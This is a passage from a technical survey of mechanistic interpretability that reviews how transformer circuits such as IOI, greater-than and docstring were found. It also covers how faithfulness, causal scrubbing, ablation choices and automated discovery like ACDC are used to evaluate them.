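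In their course notes *Circuit Discovery*, Yao and Prakash (2024) summarise the four kinds of head that the researchers identified from attention patterns. "Correct letter" heads attend from the last position to the letter of the right option and copy it. A second kind attends to all four letters about equally, and a third attends mostly to one particular letter. The fourth kind seems to amplify information already in the residual stream.

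To study how a correct letter head recognises the right letter, Lieberum and colleagues compressed its queries and keys to three dimensions each. The head still worked as well as before on exam questions. They then altered the prompts to see what these dimensions respond to. One part seemed to indicate whether a token is an option's label, and another which list item it belongs to. This suggests that an earlier part of the model selects, say, the third option, and the head then attends to the third label.

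When the researchers replaced the labels A to D with random letters, the "nth item" feature explained only some of the head's behaviour. The head may also respond to the usual letters, so the explanation fits normal exam questions better than multiple-choice questions in general.

Patching single components also gave results that Lieberum and colleagues could not fully explain. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, possibly because later layers weaken a logit that is already high. Head 24.18 had a large total effect but contributed little directly. It moves information from the text of the correct option to the last position, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries.

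The study shows that attribution, attention patterns and patching can identify important components in a model of this size, but it covers much less of the computation than the IOI circuit does. Almost all the components it identifies are at the output end, and it has only preliminary evidence about what comes before them. It also excluded knowledge of the subject matter from the start.

### How much do tasks share?

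If every task had its own circuit, a complete collection of circuits might be no easier to understand than the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for evidence that different tasks share components. They compared IOI with the coloured-objects task, in which a prompt might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. Each prompt also includes a similar question with its answer as an example.

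GPT-2 small did badly on this task, so they used GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. They first repeated the search for the IOI circuit in that model and found the same kinds of head, with mostly the same roles. One exception was the negative name mover, which in GPT-2 medium attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score. This helps the model choose the correct name instead of hindering it.

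For coloured objects, path patching revealed a similar sequence of steps. Duplicate token and induction heads act at the second "pencil" and locate the first. Heads that Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers bring information about the question to the last position. Mover heads use this information to attend to "blue" and copy it. The mover heads use repetition to find the object whose colour they copy, whereas in IOI they use it to avoid the repeated name.

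Merullo and colleagues counted the top 2 percent of heads at each stage as the circuit. On this basis, 32 heads belonged to at least one of the IOI and coloured objects circuits and 25 belonged to both, an overlap of 78 percent. Two random sets of heads of this size would share about two heads on average. Only the IOI circuit included the three inhibition heads (GPT-2 medium's counterpart of the S-inhibition heads) and the negative mover, and only the coloured objects circuit included three of the content gatherers.

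Merullo and colleagues also made rougher comparisons with two other tasks. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 medium had 18 components. Three of them were also in the IOI circuit and four in the coloured-objects circuit. A circuit for completing "The capital of France is" had 16 components, four of which were in both the IOI and coloured-objects circuits. The paper gives these overlaps as 17, 22 and 25 percent, dividing by the size of the new circuit alone. Dividing by all components in either circuit, as in the 78 percent figure, gives only about 7 percent for greater-than and IOI.

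Merullo and colleagues chose the coloured objects task partly because it seemed to need a strategy similar to the one for IOI, where the model selects one of several candidates in the text and copies it. The high overlap is therefore not typical of two tasks picked at random. They also warn that there is no settled rule for deciding which components belong to a circuit, so the exact overlap depends on the cutoff used.

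### Repairing one task with another's circuit

The comparison also suggested why GPT-2 medium does badly on the coloured objects task. The model always names one of the three colours in the question but picks the right one only 49.6 percent of the time. The three inhibition heads are active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of focusing on the wrong ones. The negative mover is nearly inactive, with most of its attention on the first token of the prompt.

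Merullo and colleagues made these four heads behave as they would in IOI. At the last position, they forced each one to put half of its attention on each of the two wrong colours, and let the rest of the model run normally:

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The adjustment caused no new mistakes, but it isn't a practical way to improve the model, because the researchers had to know the right answer, and therefore which colours were wrong, to adjust the heads. The improvement from the negative mover is also unsurprising, since that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

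The inhibition heads are better evidence of reuse. In IOI, they work mainly by changing where the mover heads attend, and they did the same here. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. This suggests that the connection between the two kinds of head works on colours as well as names, even though the model does not use it properly on this task.

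Merullo and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that information about the question reaches the last position too late for the inhibition heads to use it. This is plausible because the heads that carry the information there and the inhibition heads are in neighbouring layers, around layer 12.

In larger versions of GPT-2, the IOI and coloured objects tasks shared fewer heads. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. The heads' roles were more stable, as four of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also acted as mover heads on coloured objects and one acted as a negative mover. A larger model may have several heads that can do the same job and use different ones for different tasks. Knowing which heads matter for one task would then help less with the next, even if the same kinds of head recur.

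Induction heads seem to recur more widely. In GPT-2 small, heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads in the IOI circuit and are also among the seven heads that Hanna and colleagues name for greater-than, although Merullo and colleagues describe the two circuits as having essentially no overlap. Their usual behaviour would be useful in the greater-than task, because an induction head at the second "17" attends to "32", the token that followed the first "17".

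Hanna and colleagues also tried the greater-than circuit on other prompts. It recovered 88.9 percent of the model's performance on prices such as "ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17", but only 67.8 percent on an increasing list of years. Adding one MLP layer and two heads raised recovery on the list of years to 90.3 percent. Similar prompts therefore seem to share a core of components, though some need additional ones. Gould, Ho and colleagues studied the simpler task of naming the next day of the week in *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, and report that their findings extend to months and numbers.

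A shared circuit can also be active when it shouldn't be. When a sentence says that a war ended in 1732 and started in "17", GPT-2 small should complete the starting year with 32 or lower, but it predicts a higher number. It makes the same mistake with years BC, where later years have lower numbers. In both cases, Hanna and colleagues found that the model used the greater-than circuit. On "1732 is smaller than 17", where that circuit would have helped, the model used other components and repeated "32".

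### Animacy, a task without a short rule

Most of these tasks have a rule that a short program could apply, but predicting whether the next noun is animate depends on what the verb means. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should continue with something like a storm. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for a circuit behind this distinction in GPT-2 small and three newer models.

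The prompts have no single right answer, so Punzo and colleagues scored each one by the average logit of about 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things. A model succeeded on a pair of prompts if the score was positive for the first and negative for the second. Guessing would succeed on 25 percent of pairs, and the four models succeeded on 45 to 50 percent. They looked for circuits only in the successful cases.

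Punzo and colleagues ranked all the connections in each model with an automatic method, then added them in order until the circuit reproduced 85 percent of the difference between the two prompts. The circuit included 1.74 percent of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7 to 13 percent in the other models. They describe these circuits as larger and more spread out than those for greater-than or IOI. Most of the important components were MLP layers, some at the start of the model and others in the middle or near the end. The heads attended to much the same places whichever verb was in the sentence.

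Yet removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections destroyed almost all of the effect in every model. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the verb, so all the relevant information enters the model at one word, and the connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the most important. Cutting it would block the information before the rest of the circuit could use it. Removing 20 connections can therefore destroy the effect even if the task needs many more. The larger set is a better guide to how much of the model is needed to turn the verb into a preference for people or things.

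*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2* (2025) reports that a small fraction of the model's components, counted separately at each token position, was nearly enough for simple subject-verb agreement, but that more complex settings needed substantially more.

### What the list leaves out

Six of the nine rows cover GPT-2 models or smaller ones, and only three include a model with more than a billion parameters. Nearly all the prompts come from short templates. The main exception is the exam questions given to Chinchilla, though these also have a fixed format. Eight of the nine tasks require a single-token answer, and all nine are in English or Python.

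None of the tasks involves writing a paragraph, translating, following instructions over a conversation or deciding whether to refuse a request. Factual knowledge is also largely missing. Lieberum and colleagues left it out of their analysis, and Merullo and colleagues studied capital cities only briefly, as a comparison. In most rows, the prompt already contains the answer or the information that determines it, and the model has to find and move it. Attention heads do this, so the list probably makes them look more important, and MLP layers less important, than a wider range of tasks would.

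Multi-step reasoning is missing too. Yao and Prakash describe a study of a transformer that finds the path from the root of a tree to a chosen point. The model starts at that point and moves up towards the root about one step per layer. It has only six layers with one head each, and its makers trained it only on this puzzle. The study shows how a transformer can carry out such a search, but not that a general language model does anything similar.

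Even fewer circuits have been explained in detail. For their 2026 test of AI agents, Haklay and colleagues wanted published circuits in which people had already described what each group of components does. They used six, two of them for IOI, and the largest model was Llama-7B.

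## Testing whether a circuit accounts for the model's behaviour

After finding a set of important components, a researcher still has to check whether they are enough to explain the behaviour. The usual test is to keep the proposed circuit, replace everything outside it, and compare the result with the full model. The published circuits have done well on some versions of this test and badly on others.

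### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by three criteria. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and K is a set of heads from the circuit. F(X) is the average logit difference when only the heads in X run normally. The other heads' outputs are replaced with their averages over ABC prompts, and the MLP layers run as usual.

```
faithfulness:  |F(M) − F(C)| is small

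completeness:  |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every K

minimality:    for every head v in C, there is some K (not containing v) for which
               |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large
```

F(M) is 3.56. The circuit falls short of it by 0.46, or 13 percent, which leaves the 87 percent given in the account of the circuit.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. A researcher who finds only one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score. The completeness criterion reveals the omission, because removing the known circuit's components from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty, while the model can still do the task using the other circuit.

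The IOI circuit has 26 heads, so it has about 67 million possible sets K, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets, each class of heads, and ten sets from a greedy search, which added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random sets and the classes gave only small gaps, suggesting that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common.

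Minimality needs the set K for a similar reason. In the model with two identical circuits, removing one head has no effect while the other circuit still works. Removing the other circuit first shows that the head matters. For most of the IOI heads, Wang and colleagues used the rest of the head's own class as K, but a few heads needed a more careful choice. With these choices, removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value.

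This standard is lenient because the researchers could look for the K that made each head matter most, and an effect of 1 percent was enough to pass. It excludes heads that do nothing, but a head can pass without mattering much when the model runs normally.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit with 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit. It included the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, and two heads each from the induction and duplicate token classes, but no negative or backup name movers. Judged by faithfulness alone, it was better than the full circuit, with a gap of only 0.1.

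Completeness tests only partly distinguished the two circuits. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them, the model kept much more of its performance than the simple circuit did. The larger circuit, which has 13 more heads, behaved more like the model under these removals. But a greedy search for the worst case found similarly large gaps between the model and each circuit.

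### Causal scrubbing

Knocking out everything outside a circuit tests a list of heads. The explanation of the IOI circuit contains more than that, such as the claim that the name movers get their queries from the S-inhibition heads. Redwood's researchers developed causal scrubbing to test explanations at this level of detail. It works as follows:

1. State the hypothesis as a small graph, in which each node corresponds to a part of the model and has a proposed function.
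2. Run the model on a prompt. Wherever the hypothesis implies that some activation doesn't matter, replace it with the activation from a randomly chosen prompt.
3. Wherever the hypothesis implies that only one fact matters, replace the activation with one from a prompt on which that fact is the same.
4. Do this separately for every path back to the input, and measure how much of the model's performance survives.

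Suppose that part of a network receives a list of numbers, and a researcher hypothesises that it only checks whether the first number is at least 3. If the first number is 5, the researcher can run this part on any other list that starts with 3 or more. If the hypothesis is right, this should not change the average result. If performance falls, the part must be using something else, such as the exact value of the number.

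Scrubbing makes all the permitted replacements at once, so it can expose mistakes that a few chosen experiments would miss. But it takes a lot of compute, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied a closely related test, path patching, to induction heads.

One of the researchers who found the IOI circuit later tested it by causal scrubbing. A looser version left every MLP layer active along the circuit's paths and scrubbed all the attention heads outside the circuit. It also treated each head's queries, keys and values separately and kept only the connections in the published diagram. A stricter version kept only direct connections between the circuit's heads, apart from some input through the first MLP layer.

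| Version | Logit difference | Share of the original | Standard deviation of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layers free to act on every path | 1.85 | 50% | 57 points |
| Mostly direct connections between heads | 0.83 | 22% | 64 points |

Both results are far below 87 percent. The original test kept all the connections among the 26 heads, including any missing from the diagram. It also used average activations, whereas scrubbing uses activations from individual prompts. The lower scores therefore don't show that the 26 heads are wrong, but the diagram seems to omit much of the information that passes between them.

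The scrubbed model's scores also varied widely across prompts. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, it ranked the wrong name above the right one on about a fifth of the prompts in the looser test and over a third in the stricter one. The full model does this on less than 1 percent of prompts.

A developer of causal scrubbing has since said he wishes he had presented it as a way to derive one strong prediction from a hypothesis, rather than as a test of whether the hypothesis is right. The hypothesis is wrong or incomplete if the prediction fails, but it may still be false if the prediction succeeds.

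### How averages hide disagreement

An average can match even when no individual result does. Suppose the full model and a circuit have these logit differences on two prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Circuit | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Absolute difference | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The averages are equal, so the circuit is perfectly faithful by Wang and colleagues' formula, but its output doesn't match the model's on either prompt. It favours one name far too strongly on the first and neither name on the second. Averaging the absolute differences between the circuit and the model across prompts would reveal the problem. A reviewer raised this issue during the IOI paper's peer review.

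Later experiments on small artificial graphs showed that causal scrubbing has the same weakness when researchers look only at average loss. The experimenters had built the graphs, so they knew which hypotheses were true. Scrubbing did well in one experiment, in which a graph added four digits in a fixed order. The experimenters tested all 24 orders as hypotheses, and hypotheses further from the real order had higher loss.

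In another experiment, scrubbing gave a perfect score to a false hypothesis. The inputs were pairs of bits, and the right answer was 1 if the bits differed and 0 if they were the same. The graph simply returned the first bit, while the hypothesis was that it returned the second:

| Input | Right answer | Graph (first bit) | Hypothesis (second bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
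| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The graph is right half of the time. According to the hypothesis, the first bit is irrelevant, so scrubbing replaces it with a random one. The graph's answer is then random, and still right half of the time. Because the average loss stays the same, the hypothesis appears to explain all of the graph's performance.

This can also happen when the graph does better than chance. In another example, a graph added a list of numbers but always gave a total that was 2 too high. The last number was either 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis was that this number didn't matter. Replacing 1 with −1 lowered the total by 2, which corrected the error. Replacing −1 with 1 doubled the error to 4. Averaged over all cases, the error was still 2.

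In both examples, the graph makes mistakes that a replacement can correct, and these improvements cancel the harm done elsewhere. A graph that is always right leaves no room for improvement, so the risk is greatest in tasks that the model does badly. The experimenters recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs. Another proposal is to choose the permitted replacements that make the hypothesis look worst, rather than random ones.

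Some of scrubbing's developers defend using an average score. They argue that an explanation of why a model does well overall needn't reproduce every random fluctuation, and that a score based on individual outputs would penalise it for leaving out noise unrelated to the mechanism. This seems right when the aim is to explain average success, but an average score doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what the model will do on a particular prompt, or why it fails.

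Scrubbing also can't distinguish between two hypotheses that always give the same output. For example, if part of a network sorts a list, scrubbing that part as a whole can't show which sorting method it uses. A researcher has to break the hypothesis into smaller steps to find out.

### Dividing one score by another

Looking at individual prompts creates a new problem because most faithfulness scores are ratios, and the result depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100 percent. Dividing separately for each prompt gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent.

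*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared these two calculations on the IOI circuit. Taking the percentage for each prompt before averaging gave substantially higher scores. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model hardly distinguishes the names and the divisor is close to zero. The circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points.

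Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, found a related instability in the normalised score. This is the recovered share from activation patching, (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), with the circuit's score in place of the patched one. Wu and Barez used it to evaluate circuits that an automatic search had found for single exam questions in a model with about a billion parameters. Each score is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. They also proposed a bounded replacement:

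```
bounded score = 1 − min( |clean − circuit| / |clean − corrupted| , 1 )
```

| Question | Clean | Corrupted | Circuit | Normalised score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On the first question, the model's two scores are so close that a modest difference in the circuit's score becomes 2.15. The circuit also favours the right option, while the model slightly favours the wrong ones. On the second question, the model does better on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one, so a circuit can score above 1 by doing worse than the model.

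The bounded score always lies between 0 and 1 and treats deviations in either direction alike. In the earlier example of a circuit with logit differences of 6 and 0, it would be 0 on both prompts if the corrupted logit difference were 0. But a score of 0 doesn't show how large the deviation was or whether the circuit did better or worse than the model. Wu and Barez note that the normalised score usually stays between 0 and 1 on simple tasks such as IOI, so its problem with averaging is less serious in the older circuit papers.

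### Changing the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues found that the 87 percent figure for IOI also depends on how Wang and colleagues replaced the rest of the model. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then varied the choices for the IOI circuit:

| Original test | Variation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the outputs of whole heads | Replace individual connections | substantially higher |
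| Use averages over ABC prompts | Use values from individual ABC prompts | lower |
| Treat token positions separately | Ignore the distinction between positions | lower |
| Average about seven ABC prompts per template | Average more of them | higher |

The score was also higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. The second row is less certain than the others because the difference was statistically significant when Miller and colleagues replaced whole heads but not when they replaced connections.

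The published circuit specifies particular connections at particular positions, so the closest test of it would replace all the other connections and treat each position separately. With those settings, the median score was well over 100 percent, meaning that the circuit distinguished the two names more strongly than the full model did, whereas the original score of 87 percent had put it below the full model. The new result suggests that the replaced connections normally weaken the answer.

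Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly determines what the circuit is supposed to do. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program rather than trained, so its mechanism was known. At each position in a text, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". To do this, one attention head needs the characters' positions, which it receives through a connection from the input.

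Those positions are the same for every text of a given length, so the head still receives the right positions if the researcher replaces the connection's value with its value from another text, and the program works. Replacing the value with zeros removes the positions, and the program fails. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, but not when the replacement comes from another text.

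In an earlier comparison, three automatic search methods all seemed to miss part of the true circuit, because the searches replaced activations with values from other texts while the reference circuit assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that matched the searches' ablation method, all three recovered it perfectly.

For IOI, the circuit has to recognise that a name comes next if the ablation uses zeros, whereas it only has to choose between the names if the ablation uses averages over ABC prompts. Miller and colleagues don't recommend one method for every purpose, but they ask researchers to describe exactly what they replaced, to test claims about connections by replacing connections, and to report the worst cases as well as the average.

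### Formal tests on six circuits

A score of 87 percent is hard to interpret without some rule for what counts as good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should have about the same chance of scoring higher than the other.
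- **Independence:** once the circuit has been knocked out, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that has no function.

To test minimality, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit, assumed that these were unnecessary, and measured the effect of removing a connection from them. The circuit fails the test if removing one of its original connections has no more effect than removing one from a random path.

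They applied the tests to two circuits that people had written into models and four that researchers had found in trained ones:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-written circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

These tests are demanding, and failing one doesn't show how far a circuit is from passing. A single unnecessary connection is enough to make a circuit fail the minimality test, and the IOI circuit has hundreds of connections. A circuit can fail the independence test if some prompts are easier for both the full model and what remains after the knockout, whatever the reason. Shi and colleagues found that the published circuits were far from random parts of the model, and they included looser tests that compare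 a circuit with randomly chosen ones. They also found that removing 20 percent of the connections from two of the circuits had little effect on how well those circuits approximated the model.

The equivalence test also depends on how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not on how close their scores are. A circuit whose logit difference was always 0.1 below the model's would fail, because the model would score higher every time. The circuit with logit differences of 6 and 0, where the model has 3 and 3, would pass, because each scores higher on one prompt. The test would need to be paired with a second measure that accounts for the size of the gap between the circuit's and the model's scores.

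### Do circuits reproduce the model's mistakes?

GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name on less than 1 percent of IOI prompts, so these cases barely affect an average. A circuit could choose the right name on all of those prompts, and so disagree with the model on each of them, without losing much on the usual scores.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured separately how often a circuit chooses the same answer as the model when the model is right, and how often it makes the same mistake when the model is wrong. Their IOI test set had 100,000 prompts, of which the model got 884 wrong. They scored the circuits on all 884 and a sample of the rest.

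| Hand-found circuit | Replacement | Normalised faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | average | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI | another prompt | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Docstring | average | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring | another prompt | 0.765 | 47.2% | 38.9% |

The faithfulness of 0.956 isn't directly comparable with the earlier 87 percent, because Zhang and colleagues measured performance relative to a circuit with everything removed.

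The two columns on the right have to be read together. The IOI task offers only two names, so a coin flip would reproduce half of the model's mistakes. The hand-found circuit reproduces fewer because it nearly always chooses the right name, even when the model chooses the wrong one. Taking the replacements from other prompts raises the share of mistakes reproduced to 40.6 percent, but the circuit then disagrees with the model more often when the model is right.

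With average replacements, the docstring circuit's faithfulness is almost exactly 1, the ideal value, yet the circuit and the model often disagree on individual prompts. The model is wrong on about 35 percent of these prompts, and combining the two agreement rates shows that the circuit chooses a different answer from the model on more than a third of all prompts.

Circuits found by automatic searches also failed to reproduce most of the model's mistakes. With average replacements, the tested IOI circuits reproduced between 11.4 and 41.7 percent of them, although some of the searches had tried to match the model's full output and not just the right answer. In a follow-up, giving the mistakes half of the total weight in one search raised the share reproduced from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, but agreement on the prompts the model got right fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent.

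One objection is that models tend to make mistakes when the choice is close, and a small disturbance can then change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared mistakes with correct answers on which the model had been equally undecided. The gap narrowed or disappeared on some exam questions, but not for any of the IOI circuits they tested.

They also tried to find out what the hand-found IOI circuit was missing. They searched for heads at particular positions that would restore the model's mistakes and added 63 of them to the circuit. On a separate set of 26,000 prompts, including 225 mistakes, the results were:

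| Circuit | Mistakes reproduced | Right answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-found circuit | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| Hand-found circuit with a fixed bias towards the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.93% |
| Hand-found circuit with 63 random additions of the same kind | 17.3–41.3% | not given here |
| Hand-found circuit with the 63 selected additions | 75.1% | 98.93% |

The median for the random additions was 29.3 percent, so the improvement comes mostly from which heads Zhang and colleagues added, rather than how many. With the selected additions, the circuit reproduced 137 more mistakes than the original but lost 106 right answers.

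Many of the 137 mistakes depend on the object in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with information from the same prompt with "snack" as the object. The circuit then chose the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this with the S-inhibition heads' outputs held fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. The object therefore seems to affect how strongly these heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, but the experiment doesn't show which property of the object matters.

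A smaller group of mistakes involves the name movers' keys, which Wang and colleagues had set aside. Restoring the keys at the position of the right name reproduced 35 of the 137 mistakes. Ignoring the keys may be good enough for typical prompts but fail on some that the model gets wrong.

Zhang and colleagues consider it necessary, but not sufficient, for a circuit to reproduce the model's mistakes if it is to fully explain the model's behaviour. Whether a circuit needs to meet this requirement depends on what is claimed about it. The IOI circuit can be a good account of how GPT-2 small usually finds the right name without explaining why it fails on some prompts. The circuit would then be a poor tool for diagnosing errors, which is one use people hope to make of circuits.

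### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this leads them to the right one. Nearly the same group wrote the study of mistakes, so the two criticisms are not independent.

Geng and colleagues made new circuits by swapping some of the connections or heads in published circuits for others, keeping the size the same. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's. They then measured how often it gave the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts, with replacements from individual prompts. (For greater-than, they counted whether the predicted year was late enough.) A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the second measure. The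 table gives the share of misranked pairs for each kind of replacement in the faithfulness score:

| Task | Another prompt | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

They found more misranking among circuits from four automatic search methods. With replacements from other prompts, the rates were between 13.2 and 24.4 percent.

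In those misranked pairs, the better-scoring circuit was on average only 0.9 to 2 percentage points worse. Each circuit's agreement was measured on 100 prompts with three replacements per prompt, so one percentage point is three runs out of 300. Some of these reversals might disappear with more prompts. Sampling error is a much less likely explanation for the greater-than result with zeros, where the better-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 points worse.

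But the second measure always used replacements from other prompts, so the two measures tested the circuit under different conditions whenever the faithfulness score used zeros or averages. Miller and colleagues had already shown that different ablations can require different circuits, so a "worse" circuit in the last two columns may be worse under only one type of ablation. The second measure also doesn't directly show the mechanism in the undisturbed model, because it too replaces everything outside the circuit.

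Small models whose mechanisms the researchers knew in advance provide stronger evidence. In one of these models, scoring with zero ablation misranked 71.7 percent of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. The higher-scoring circuits were on average 61 points worse at reproducing the model's answers. With replacement values from other prompts, the misranking rate for the same model was only 1.1 percent, so this is mainly evidence against zero ablation.

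Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to the altered inputs that a circuit receives when the signals outside it are replaced. A circuit can score well because it happens to work well with those inputs. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored the original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

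This shows that the ranking can depend on a small part of the surroundings, but it is weaker evidence that the original signals correct the ranking. The researchers tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, and a ranking has only two possible orders, so even an arbitrary change might often reverse it. The explanation would be more convincing if arbitrary signals on the same connections reversed far fewer rankings.

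### Using several tests together

Because each score can fail in its own way, some researchers now recommend reporting several. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a software library from the company Lexsi Labs that runs six checks on a circuit:

| Check | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | replace everything outside the circuit with its value from a corrupted prompt |
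| Ablation | replace everything outside the circuit with zeros or averages, and report each result |
| Stability | repeat the search on different samples of prompts and compare the circuits |
| Robustness | reword the prompts, add irrelevant sentences, or change the right answer in other ways |
| Baselines | compare the circuit with random ones of the same size and with parts chosen by the size of their weights |
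| Generalisation | test the same circuit on a related task |

The stability check uses two measures. One divides the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The other compares how the two searches ranked all the components, which avoids choosing a cutoff.

A circuit that passes only the first check may depend on one kind of replacement, which the second check would reveal. The baselines help researchers interpret scores. A score of 0.6, for example, is impressive if random circuits of the same size score 0.1, but not if they score 0.55. The six results are not fully independent, because the patching and ablation checks use the normalised score that Wu and Barez criticised, and the library also recommends it for some generalisation tests. Seth and colleagues deal with part of the problem by marking a result as invalid when the clean and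 corrupted scores are too close. They also leave scores outside the range from 0 to 1 visible by default, so that researchers can see when a circuit has reversed the model's behaviour.

The library doesn't combine the results into a single verdict, so the researcher must decide which failures matter for the claim. None of the six checks separates the prompts that the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the agreement rates on these two groups, at several circuit sizes where the search method allows. A smaller gap between the two rates is not enough by itself, because a circuit can also close the gap by getting worse on the prompts that the model answers correctly.

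## Whether other methods find the same circuit

Researchers can also check a circuit by repeating the search with a different method. A person searching by hand may stop when the results make sense, whereas an automatic search applies the same rule to every connection. If both find similar circuits, the one found by hand is less likely to be a product of the researchers' choices. The two approaches are not fully independent, though, because most automatic searches use the same kinds of prompts and replacement values as the hand searches and divide the model into the same heads and MLP layers.

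### Removing connections one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, modelled their search on the way people had found circuits by hand. Conmy had also worked on the IOI circuit. Their method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts with every connection in the model and works backwards from the output:

```
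H = the whole model
for each component, from the output back to the input:
    for each connection into that component:
        give the connection its value from the corrupted prompt
        if D(H without the connection) − D(H) < τ:
            remove the connection for good
```

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the prompts, which measures how far H's output probabilities are from the full model's. It is zero when they are identical. The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Removed connections keep their corrupted values for the rest of the search, so the result of each test can depend on which connections have already been removed.

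For IOI, Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from one template, with ABC prompts as the corrupted versions. The search took eight minutes on one graphics processor and kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. The nine included name movers and S-inhibition heads but no negative name movers. Conmy and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about whether the nine also included previous token heads. With a much lower threshold, the search kept 443 of the model's 32,923 connections. This larger circuit included the previous token heads and the negative name movers, but also several heads that Wang and colleagues do not mention, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

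When Conmy and colleagues had the search maximise the logit difference instead of matching the model's full output, it did not find the negative name movers at any threshold, because removing them raises the logit difference.

For the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which are among the 262 in the hand-found circuit as Conmy and colleagues reconstructed it. Those 68 cover all five types of component in the circuit, but ACDC left out about three quarters of the circuit's connections.

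ACDC can also miss half of a redundant mechanism. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. ACDC removes the first head it tests, because the other still works, and then has to keep the second. The resulting circuit works but lacks one of the heads, and the order of testing determines which.

### Estimating effects from gradients

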